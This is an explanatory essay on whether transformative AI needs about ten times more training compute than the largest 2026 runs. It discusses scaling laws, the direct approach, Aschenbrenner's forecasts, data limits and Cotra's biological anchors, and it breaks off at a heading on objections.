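# Whether Transformative AI Needs Ten Times More Training Compute

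## What the question asks and how much compute training uses today

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The largest training runs of 2026 use roughly 10^27 operations, more than 50 million times as many as OpenAI used for its first GPT model in 2018. Models have become far more capable since then, and AI companies are now building data centres for considerably larger runs. Many people in the industry expect that more compute will eventually produce AI that changes the world economy. Researchers disagree about whether that requires another tenfold increase, to about 10^28 operations, whether such an increase would be enough, and whether more compute is what current systems need at all.

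### Transformative AI and AGI

Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world is at least comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition depends on effects rather than test scores or specific skills, a system that automated scientific research and little else might meet it. A system that matched people in most mental work could still not meet the definition for years if cost, regulation or slow adoption kept it out of use.

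Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though there is no agreement on exactly what counts. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, this definition requires both competence across many kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without a person directing each step.

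The difference between the two terms began to matter in practice in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, although Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* notes that he had already dated its arrival to March. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs one of the benchmarks that Astra nearly completed, said the result did not prove AGI. If Brockman is right, AGI needs no more training compute than Astra used. How much transformative AI needs is still an open question, because nothing on the scale of an industrial revolution has followed yet.

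### How to count computation

Training compute is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of decimal numbers. A computer stores such a number as a sign, a string of digits and an exponent that sets the position of the decimal point. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* explains that general-purpose computers typically use 32 bits to store each number, while AI developers get good results with 16, 8 or even 4.

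Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's advertised figures are double these because they assume the chip can skip many multiplications by zero, a shortcut that is of almost no use in training. The hardware needed to perform a given number of FLOP therefore depends on the precision. Training compute, which is a total measured in FLOP, is also easy to confuse with hardware speed, which is a rate measured in FLOP per second.

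Most of the total comes from the size of the model and the amount of data. A language model contains up to trillions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and learns by predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a long stream of text. After its predictions, the training procedure nudges the parameters towards values that would have predicted better. A common rule of thumb puts the cost at six FLOP per parameter per token:

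training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only the parameters in use. "Ten times more training compute" can describe different models, because a developer could use ten times the parameters, ten times the text, or about 3.2 times as much of each.

### What laboratories spend compute on

The text-prediction stage just described is called pretraining. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. In RL, the model attempts tasks such as math problems or programming jobs, and the training procedure adjusts it according to a score. Training compute here means the total compute used for one model's pretraining and RL. A frontier run is a training run that was among the largest at the time.

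Two other uses compete with training for the same chips. Experiment compute is used for research runs that test ideas, most of which never become products. Inference compute is used to run a finished model, either to answer customers or to let it reason for longer on a hard problem.

The final training runs of released models use a smaller share of compute than the public attention to them might suggest. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and training. In 2024, research and training had the larger share, but most of that went to experiments rather than final runs.

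A company can increase its total research compute while its largest training run shrinks, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that GPT-5's final run was smaller than that of GPT-4.5, a model from earlier the same year. It also argues that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop when experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A company can also make a much larger run without a much larger budget by taking compute from experiments or from serving customers.

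### The compute threshold

The compute threshold is the least training compute with which someone could train transformative AI, given the algorithms available on a stated date. Nobody knows its value, but the effect of the next tenfold increase depends on whether the threshold is within reach of today's largest runs (10^27 FLOP), within reach only of runs ten times larger (10^28 FLOP), or beyond both.

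If the threshold lies below 10^27, developers already have enough compute and do not need the next tenfold increase. Something else must then explain why AI has not yet transformed the world. Developers may have trained their models on the wrong tasks or not yet built the right tools around them, or businesses may not have had time to adopt what exists.

If the threshold lies between 10^27 and 10^28, the tenfold increase is both necessary and sufficient. This is the narrowest of the possible ranges, and the only one in which building the next generation of data centres would alone determine whether AI becomes transformative.

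If the threshold is above 10^28, a tenfold increase would not be enough, and the next round of training runs would not produce transformative AI. The increase might still be a useful step. If the threshold were 3×10^28, for example, it would cover most of the distance on a logarithmic scale.

Finally, there may be no amount of training compute that is enough for present methods to produce transformative AI. If these methods lack an ability that scale does not supply, such as learning durably from experience after training, then compute is the wrong thing to measure. A threshold of, say, 10^40 FLOP would be much the same in practice, since nobody could pay for the run.

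Few forecasters would commit to one of these answers, so it is more natural to spread probability over a range of thresholds and ask how much of it falls between 10^27 and 10^28. Someone who was certain that the threshold lay between 10^27 and 10^35, and thought each order of magnitude equally likely, would give the next tenfold increase a one-in-eight chance of reaching it. Giving it better odds requires a reason to think that the threshold is close.

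#### Why the date of the algorithms matters

The training compute that transformative AI needs falls as algorithmic efficiency improves, which is the factor by which a newer method reduces the compute needed for the same performance. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the threshold is 4×10^28 FLOP with the algorithms of autumn 2026, so a run of 10^28 would fail. If researchers then find methods that need an eighth of the compute, the threshold drops to 5×10^27, and the same run would be enough. Another eightfold gain lowers it to about 6×10^26, less than Astra's estimated total, so the next tenfold increase in compute would be unnecessary even without faster chips. A claim that transformative AI "needs" 10^28 FLOP is therefore incomplete unless it says which date's algorithms it assumes.

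Analysts often use effective compute, which multiplies physical training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, projects that the physical compute of the largest models will rise about fifteenfold between 2026 and 2028. It adds a further factor of two, for a thirtyfold rise in effective compute, because the later models would be sparser, meaning that a smaller fraction of their parameters works on any one token. It then lowers the estimate to perhaps twentyfold because it expects the 2028 model to have 4.5 times less data than it could use. These are one forum writer's estimates, but they illustrate how effective compute can grow faster than physical compute and how a shortage of data can narrow the difference.

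#### Why the definition matters

The threshold also depends on what "transformative" means, so two people who agree on every technical fact about scaling can still give opposite answers. The industrial revolution took generations. If an effect of that size can arrive equally slowly, through decades of adoption and gradual improvement in the products around the models, then systems of Astra's class might already qualify, and the threshold would be below 10^27. The bar is much higher if "transformative" means a comparable change within a few years, with AI doing most research and most office work.

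Any threshold in training compute also depends on inference compute, the compute used to run the model after training. A model that fails at a task when it answers immediately may succeed when it reasons for hours.

### Estimates from GPT-1 to GPT-6 Astra

The baseline of 10^27 is an estimate, because the large AI companies do not disclose the details of how they train their systems. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", so outsiders have to estimate the quantities.

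The New York Times compiled such estimates for OpenAI's models in an article that the Oman Observer republished as *What are data centers doing?* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5×10^26 FLOP to train, which places it between GPT-4 and Astra.

| Model | Year | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the model above | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
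| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8×10^19 | | Internazionale |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5×10^21 | about 280 | Internazionale |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6×10^24 | about 520 | Internazionale |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | about 8 | Internazionale |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5×10^26 | about 24 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10^27 | about 2 | Internazionale |

Construction Physics puts GPT-2's training compute at 2.3×10^21 FLOP, less than half the newspaper's figure, even though anyone can download the model's parameters. The two sources agree exactly on GPT-4, but that probably reflects a common origin more than precision. Outsiders know less about recent models, so it seems reasonable to assume an error of at least a factor of two for those.

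Epoch AI has not confirmed the Astra figure. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in its database was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, and its summary of findings still named Grok 4 as the largest known run after Astra's release. None of the short analyses listed in its *Data Insights* between mid-September and mid-November 2026 gives a newer estimate of the largest run. Astra may not be the only model of about this size, since the LessWrong post puts a 2026 model, "probably" Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3×10^27 FLOP. Allowing for a factor of two in either direction, the largest runs of 2026 used between 5×10^26 and 2×10^27 FLOP, and a further tenfold increase would reach between 5×10^27 and 2×10^28.

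The series also shows that OpenAI's model numbers no longer track scale as they once did. Earlier GPT releases were each about 100 times larger than the one before, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining alone. OpenAI reached roughly that total only with GPT-6. Training compute grew by a factor of about 45 from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, where the old pattern would have meant a factor of 10,000. Astra scored highest on Epoch's composite index of benchmarks, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but its results do not come from an increase in scale like the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

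### Checking the Astra estimate

The public details about the hardware are enough for a rough check. OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its largest training run so far and used more than 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic, at its Stargate site in Texas. Huang identified the GPUs as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026).

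A Blackwell GPU can perform about 2.5×10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. No large run sustains the peak rate, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. If the run achieved 40 per cent of the peak, each GPU delivered about 10^15 useful FLOP per second, and:

100,000 GPUs × 10^15 FLOP per second = 10^20 FLOP per second

10^27 FLOP ÷ 10^20 FLOP per second = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

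The Argentine news site Infobae reports a run of 90 to 120 days, which at this speed gives between 7.8×10^26 and 1.04×10^27 FLOP. It also estimates an operating cost of $500 million to $1 billion, assuming a GPU costs $2.50 to $3.50 an hour, and its arithmetic is correct. The compute range is consistent with "nearly 10^27", but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Infobae gives no source for the duration, which someone may have derived from a compute estimate. The training precision is also unknown. If OpenAI did most of the training with 8-bit numbers, the same chips could have performed up to twice as many operations in the same time. The check therefore shows only that "nearly 10^27" is plausible for the disclosed hardware.

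At these speeds, the run's 100,000 Blackwell GPUs equal about 250,000 H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate of OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, so the company's largest run was equivalent to roughly a seventh of the capacity it had months earlier.

### What a full factor of ten would take

Huang has said that 400,000 GPUs will come online for what follows Astra. Infobae calculates that they would need about 1.2 gigawatts of power and might fill the entire Texas site, and it notes that the forecast gives no start date. In another 116-day run with the same chips and precision, 400,000 GPUs would deliver 4×10^27 FLOP. That is a fourfold increase, so a tenfold increase would require a further factor of 2.5 from other sources.

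A longer training run could supply ten times more compute on its own, but it would have to last 290 days. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI suggests that the trend toward longer runs may end around 2027, because a developer that commits its chips to one very long run cannot use them for anything else, and a rival that starts later can use better hardware and methods.

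Lower precision could provide up to twice the compute if Astra's training used mainly 16-bit numbers and the model learns as well with less precise arithmetic. Newer chips alone could close the gap if they improved on Blackwell as much as Blackwell improved on the H100, about 2.5 times at 16 bits. A combination is perhaps more realistic. If 8-bit arithmetic doubled the speed of the 400,000 GPUs, a 145-day run would reach 10^28 FLOP.

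## The case that ten times more training compute will be enough

The argument that a run of about 10^28 FLOP could produce transformative AI has three premises.

Premise 1: A language model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute grows.

Premise 2: As prediction error falls, models gain new abilities.

Premise 3: The abilities that transformative AI needs, and that today's models lack, will appear by about 10^28 FLOP.

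Few people defend the argument in exactly this form. Most believers in scaling also expect better algorithms to contribute, and they usually predict the year transformative AI will arrive rather than the number of FLOP it will take. Separating the premises is still useful because the evidence for them is uneven. Hundreds of training runs support the claim about prediction error, but the claim about 10^28 FLOP rests largely on judgement.

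### How prediction error falls with compute

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data or training compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted their errors to this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is not fully predictable. N is the number of parameters, and A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size. D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^β is the extra error from limited training data. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Together, the two terms are the reducible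 error, the only part that more compute can remove. Researchers call the formula the Chinchilla law, after a model the team built to test its findings.

Training compute, C, is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. The error is lowest when N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). Both terms then shrink at the same rate, and the law reduces to a simpler one, which Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, writes as:

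L = E + K/C^κ, where κ = αβ/(α+β)

The reducible error is KC^−κ, where C is training compute and K is a constant. The 2022 exponents, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, give κ = 0.155. Ten times more compute therefore cuts the reducible error by 30 per cent, because 10^−0.155 is 0.70.

Those exponents were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. The original team's fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, and rounding in the published exponents made the fit worse. The refit gives a somewhat larger return on compute, as does a separate fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which used a different collection of web text and assumed that the two exponents were equal.

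| Fit | α | β | κ | Fall in reducible error from ten times more compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.155 | 30% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | 34% |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.176 | 33% |

Little reducible error remains at the scale of today's largest runs, so cutting it by a third changes total error very little. With the refitted constants, a model trained with 10^27 FLOP and the best balance of model size and data would have a total error of about 1.859, of which only 0.042 is reducible. At 10^28 FLOP the total would be about 1.845. The tenfold increase would thus lower total error by less than 1 per cent. The step from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP removes about eight times as much error in absolute terms.

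These figures also extrapolate the law far beyond the training runs used to derive it. When Hoffmann and colleagues compared models at fixed compute budgets, the largest budget was 3×10^21 FLOP, less than 1/300,000 of Astra's estimated total. One reason to trust such extrapolation is that OpenAI reported predicting GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirmed Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on how to divide compute between parameters and data.

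Predicting the error itself at much larger amounts of compute is harder. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla law's predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted runs widened. *Skaling* (2026) tested a modified formula, which cut the error of the most distant predictions about sixfold in one test but by only about 6 per cent in another. Ten times more compute will very likely lower a model's prediction error, but the size of the fall at 10^28 FLOP is uncertain.

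The law also covers only pretraining. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that later training stages have started to match or overtake pretraining in compute use. Those stages often rely on reinforcement learning, and Lu notes that researchers have not agreed on a formula for it. If a developer spends most of the next tenfold increase on those stages, the 30 per cent figure does not apply.

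### From prediction error to imitating an expert

A fall in prediction error from 1.859 to 1.845 does not show what a model can do. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposed the direct approach, a way to translate prediction error into performance, as an alternative to forecasts that start from biology. Its central assumption is that if a skilled judge cannot tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model must be at least as competent as the expert.

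Suppose a judge reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. Each token is a little more likely under one explanation than the other, so the evidence builds up as the judge reads. When a person wrote the text, the average evidence per token equals L − E, which is the reducible error. A model with half the reducible error can therefore go undetected for about twice as long. For an ideal judge, who knows the exact probabilities and wants to be 90 per cent sure, their formula gives approximately:

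tokens needed = 1.76 / (L − E)

With the refitted law, an ideal judge would need about 42 tokens to identify a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. Human readers miss most of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply this number by a "slowdown" factor. If a human expert needs 50 times as much text as the ideal judge, the model goes undetected for about 2,100 tokens.

The remaining step is to decide how long a model must go undetected before it could do the work in question. Barnett and Besiroglu give chess as an example. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to recognise that the opponent is a machine, and almost every game ends sooner, then the machine probably plays at about grandmaster level. For transformative AI, they use written text. They reason that a model that can imitate an expert throughout a long piece of intellectual work could do that work.

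The result is an upper bound on the compute threshold, because a model can be competent without resembling a person. A Go program can play very well in a style no human would use. Similarly, an AI system might transform research long before its papers could pass for a scientist's.

To calculate the bound, Barnett and Besiroglu averaged the guesses of colleagues at Epoch. The middle value for the slowdown is about 53, with a range from about 10 at the 15th percentile to 289 at the 85th. The middle value for the required length is about 21,000 tokens, with a range from about 3,100 to 142,000 between the same percentiles. With the 2022 constants, these middle values put the bound near 10^35 FLOP. The refit lowers it to about 3×10^32 FLOP, still tens of thousands of times more than the next tenfold increase would provide.

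The direct approach therefore gives little support for the claim that 10^28 FLOP will be enough. Ten times more compute lengthens the undetected passage by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5, from 2,100 tokens to about 3,200 in the example above. If the two ranges are independent and the absence of transformative AI rules out every value below 10^27, the chance that the bound lies between 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP is about 4 per cent with the 2022 constants and 6 per cent with the refit. These odds may be too high, because Barnett and Besiroglu argue that a run which fails to produce transformative AI is also evidence against thresholds slightly above the compute it used.

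Someone who thinks ten times more compute will be enough can reply that the estimate is only an upper bound, so the true threshold may be far lower, and that its inputs are uncertain. Barnett and Besiroglu call the estimate highly speculative and say that nobody has tested the method. They propose measuring the slowdown by showing volunteers a text word by word and asking them to signal when they are 90 per cent sure who wrote it. This experiment would not settle how long an imitation has to last before it is economically important, which they consider an even larger uncertainty. The calculation also relies on a scaling law fitted to a particular collection of text, and expert work may follow a different curve.

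### Counting orders of magnitude

Other proponents extrapolate from the abilities of past models instead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument of this kind in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He counts orders of magnitude of effective compute.

Leopold Aschenbrenner estimates that GPT-4 used 3,000 to 10,000 times more physical compute than GPT-2, and that better algorithms multiplied the gain by another 10 to 100. Over those four years, he writes, models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He expected physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each to keep growing about threefold a year. Together, they would give developers about 100,000 times GPT-4's effective compute by the end of 2027, and he expected another equally large jump in ability.

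He also counted on "unhobbling", his term for removing obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has, for example by letting it reason step by step or giving it tools. He thought all three sources of progress together made it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

The next tenfold increase in training compute would roughly complete his count. Astra used about 45 times more physical compute than GPT-4, or 1.7 orders of magnitude, and three and a half years of algorithmic progress at his rate would add about as much again. A run of 10^28 FLOP at the end of 2027 would be 2.7 orders of magnitude above GPT-4 in physical compute and about 2.4 in algorithmic efficiency, a combined factor of slightly more than 100,000. Because nearly half of those orders of magnitude come from algorithms, his argument supports the claim that 10^28 FLOP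 might be enough with the methods of late 2027, but gives much less support for it with the methods of 2026.

The comparison with schoolchildren is the weakest part of the argument. The trend in effective compute does not imply that the gap between a high-school student and an AI researcher equals the gap between a preschooler and a high-school student. Models also acquire skills in a different order from children. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that GPT-4 was far better than smart students at some tasks and incapable of others, but he attributes most of its failures to obstacles that developers could remove.

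Benjamin Todd, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made a more guarded case in 2025 for taking AGI by 2030 seriously. He argued that larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better agents (systems that carry out many steps towards a goal) would probably all keep improving AI until about 2028. After that, money and other inputs would become hard to expand at the same pace. Either AI would by then be contributing substantially to its own research, or progress would slow. He considered the two about equally likely.

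Aschenbrenner's forecast has held up well on inputs since 2024, but its record on results is mixed. *How did Leopold do?*, a 2026 review of his predictions, found that investment and algorithmic efficiency were ahead of his schedule and benchmark scores were broadly in line with it. The sudden qualitative leap he described had not come, and AI systems were not yet the "drop-in" colleagues he expected, although his 2027 deadline had not passed.

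People who think more compute will be enough also have a new example, which Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, described in July 2026 in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. In late 2025, many people in the industry thought useful agents would require a major advance such as continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training. Within two months, programmers were giving whole projects to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Wiblin saw no progress on continual learning in that time. The best explanation he knows is that more data, more compute and reinforcement learning made the models less likely to fail at any one step of a long task.

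### Whether lower error brings the missing abilities

Wiblin explains how a small improvement could have a large practical effect. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a model fails at 1 per cent of them, and any failure ruins the whole task. The model will finish the task 37 per cent of the time. If the failure rate falls by 30 per cent, to 0.7 per cent, it will finish about half the time. A customer might start to delegate such work around then, even though the improvement was gradual. But nobody has shown that failures per step fall in line with the reducible error, and prediction error may be a poor guide to usefulness.

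In *Will scaling work?* (2023), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, presents the disagreement as a debate between an invented believer and sceptic. The sceptic points out that models already predict the next token better than people do, yet people still do most of the work. Many benchmark questions, such as who was president when Bill Clinton was born, reward memory. On SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems, GPT-4 solved only 1.7 per cent.

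The believer replies that good prediction requires understanding. To continue a passage from *The Selfish Gene*, a model has to understand the gene-centred view of evolution. Models trained on code also become better at reasoning in ordinary language. The believer also sees no reason why progress should stop between mediocre and advanced reasoning.

Progress on software has since supported the believer's view. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, the best models often completed software tasks that would take a professional 12 to 24 hours. This is imperfect evidence that lower prediction error caused the progress, because AI companies had also concentrated on programming and trained their models directly on tasks that could be checked automatically.

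Even if lower error brings new abilities, the scaling law does not predict when a particular one will appear. Lu points out that the law relates changes in error to changes in compute and does not guarantee any level of capability at a given budget. Genewein and colleagues add that some abilities may seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score the tests. Giving credit only for a perfect answer can make steady improvement look abrupt. This partly supports the case for ten times more compute, because researchers could forecast a gradually improving skill if they measured it well. But they would need such a measure for each skill that transformative AI requires, and they do not have one for work that lasts months.

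Genewein and colleagues also report relatively broad agreement that the current approach is insufficient for human-level AGI. They list continual learning, much longer memory and robust decision-making among the missing capabilities. People who think ten times more training compute will be enough can answer that critics said similar things about agents in 2025 and soon turned out to be wrong.

That answer works better for some failures than for others. Wiblin reports a rule of thumb from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. It says that among tasks of the length at which a model succeeds half the time, the model always completes about a third, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Greater reliability or more attempts can turn occasional successes into regular ones. But the model has no partial success to build on in the tasks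 it never completes, and it is an open question whether ten times more compute would supply what is missing.

### Whether the data will run out

A larger training run also needs more data. Patel's sceptic estimates that training a model to write a scientific paper indistinguishable from a human one would take 10^35 FLOP, much as the direct approach implies. Such a run would need about 100,000 times more high-quality text than seems to exist. The sceptic thinks that repeating text and adding images or video might help somewhat, but could not make up the shortfall.

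The gap is far smaller for the next tenfold increase. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that Besiroglu and colleagues found close to optimal, a 10^27 run would use about 58 trillion tokens and a 10^28 run about 180 trillion. *Situational Awareness* puts Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, at more than 100 trillion tokens raw and about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. A 10^28 run on the deduplicated text alone would have to make about six passes over it. The essay cites research in which repetition lost nearly all its value after about 16 passes, so six passes would probably still teach the model something, though less than new text would.

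This calculation is rough. Companies have data beyond Common Crawl, but they also discard much of the web as worthless, and sparse models can use more data than the calculation allows for. A data shortage as large as the one projected on LessWrong for 2028 would make the next tenfold increase in compute less useful, but it would not necessarily stop the training run.

Believers mostly expect models to generate the missing data themselves. Patel's believer describes how this could work with reinforcement learning. A model that solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts can learn from that success until it solves the problem 10 times in 100, then 90, and then move on to harder ones. The model does not have to judge its own work perfectly, because recognising a good solution is often easier than producing one. The sceptic objected in 2023 that nobody had shown reinforcement learning to increase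 a model's underlying abilities. That objection is weaker now that companies use reinforcement learning on a large scale and Wiblin credits it with part of the progress in agents.

Genewein and colleagues also think that simulations and longer reasoning could turn additional compute into useful data. They warn that repeatedly training a model on its own unfiltered output can make it worse, so something has to separate good results from bad. A computer can run a program or check a formal proof in moments, but it can't quickly establish whether a research programme was worth starting or whether a year of management decisions was sound. Human text offers little help with such work because, as Patel's sceptic notes, it contains very few useful examples of month-long tasks.

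Patel gave a 70 per cent chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30 per cent chance that the sceptic was right. Training compute could grow tenfold several times by then, so someone who accepts his odds need not expect the next tenfold increase to be enough.

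## The case that more training compute is required

Transformative AI could require more training compute than any existing model has used, even if the next tenfold increase would not be enough. People who think more compute is required cite estimates that put the threshold above 10^27 FLOP, and note that the largest advances so far came with much larger training runs. The direct approach cannot support their view, because it gives only an upper bound on the compute required. The best-known estimate of the threshold itself starts from the human brain.

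### How the biological anchors report works

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Ajeya Cotra wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She set a high bar for "transformative": the model would have to speed up the world's economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3 per cent a year to 30 per cent. Her main formula is:

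training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the amount of thinking or reading a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon length, the subjective time a model must run before the training procedure can measure whether a small change improved it. The last term, K × P^α, is the number of these runs that training needs, which grows with the parameter count, P.

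Cotra's example of a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person shows how the formula works. She assumed a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size, with 10^11 operations per subjective second and 3 billion parameters. People need hours to learn a game, so she set the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. With her estimates of K = 1,700 and α = 0.8:

10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3×10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2×10^25 FLOP

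This is about what OpenAI later used for GPT-4. A transformative model would have to be far larger. Cotra estimated that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. She multiplied this by ten because she judged 2020 network designs to be less efficient than the brain, which gives F = 10^16. She then used the usual ratio of operations to parameters in existing networks to estimate that the model would need about 3×10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

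Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. Predicting the next token has a very short horizon, because the model gets feedback on every token. Learning a profession may have a long one, since it can take months to find out whether one way of learning works better than another. Cotra thought a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and that evolution had selected for this ability over generations lasting months or years. But she also listed ways around long horizons. For example, developers could reward a model for actions that experts approve of instead of waiting for the results, or skills learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones.

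She therefore split the formula's results into three "anchors" with short, medium and long horizons, and added three based on other biological quantities. For each anchor she used probability distributions instead of single numbers.

| Anchor | Basis | Median (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
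| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, typical horizon of 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, horizon of years | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, typical horizon of 9 hours | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, typical horizon of a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
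| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts at only 10^24 FLOP, which people who doubt the need for more compute cite as evidence. Cotra multiplied it by about 1,000, partly because AI models need far more experience than people to learn a task. For every anchor, she then excluded thresholds below 10^23 FLOP, gave less weight to those between 10^23 and 10^27, and left higher ones unchanged. She did this because the largest run she knew of had used about 10^23 FLOP, and she expected that if that or slightly more were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model.

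### What the distribution implies for the next factor of ten

An even spread of probability between 10^27 and 10^35 FLOP gives the next factor of ten a one-in-eight chance. Cotra's weights give it less.

Her medians first need adjusting for six years of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports an estimate from Epoch AI that algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year. At that rate, the algorithms of October 2026 need about a thousandth as much compute as those of July 2020. This lowers the short-horizon median from 10^31 to 10^28 FLOP, and the medium-horizon median from 3×10^34 to 3×10^31.

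Cotra shows the spread around each median in charts, so this rough calculation assumes that each anchor's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. About 86 per cent of the probability then lies above 10^27 FLOP. If the absence of transformative AI rules out every lower threshold, the chance that the threshold lies between 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP is between 6 and 7 per cent. A standard deviation of two or four orders of magnitude barely changes this result. With the much slower algorithmic progress that Cotra expected, the chance is about 3 per cent.

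Cotra's distribution gives good support to the view that today's runs are too small for today's algorithms, but little support to the view that runs ten times larger would be enough. It also leaves open whether the missing effective compute has to come from hardware. That depends partly on whether researchers can find better algorithms without larger runs.

The short-horizon anchor matters most for the next tenfold increase. Its adjusted median is 10^28. Under the same assumptions, a forecaster who relied on this anchor alone would give that increase about a one-in-five chance of reaching the threshold.

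Progress since 2020 is some reason to put more weight on that anchor. Much of the training of today's models is next-token prediction, which has a very short horizon, yet the best models often complete the long software tasks that Wiblin described. In 2020, Cotra had seen no strong demonstration of a model learning something that would take a person several minutes to learn, such as a new video game. OpenAI now reports that Astra scored 99 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, although it scored 62.7 per cent in the ARC Prize Foundation's like-for-like test.

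Alexander draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks the shortest horizon is ruled out because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not AGI. But he treats the horizon as the length of task a finished model can handle, whereas in Cotra's formula it is the length of experience that goes into each piece of feedback during training. Cotra also expected some skills to carry over to longer tasks, though nobody has yet shown that they carry over to work lasting months.

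### Objections to the biological estimates

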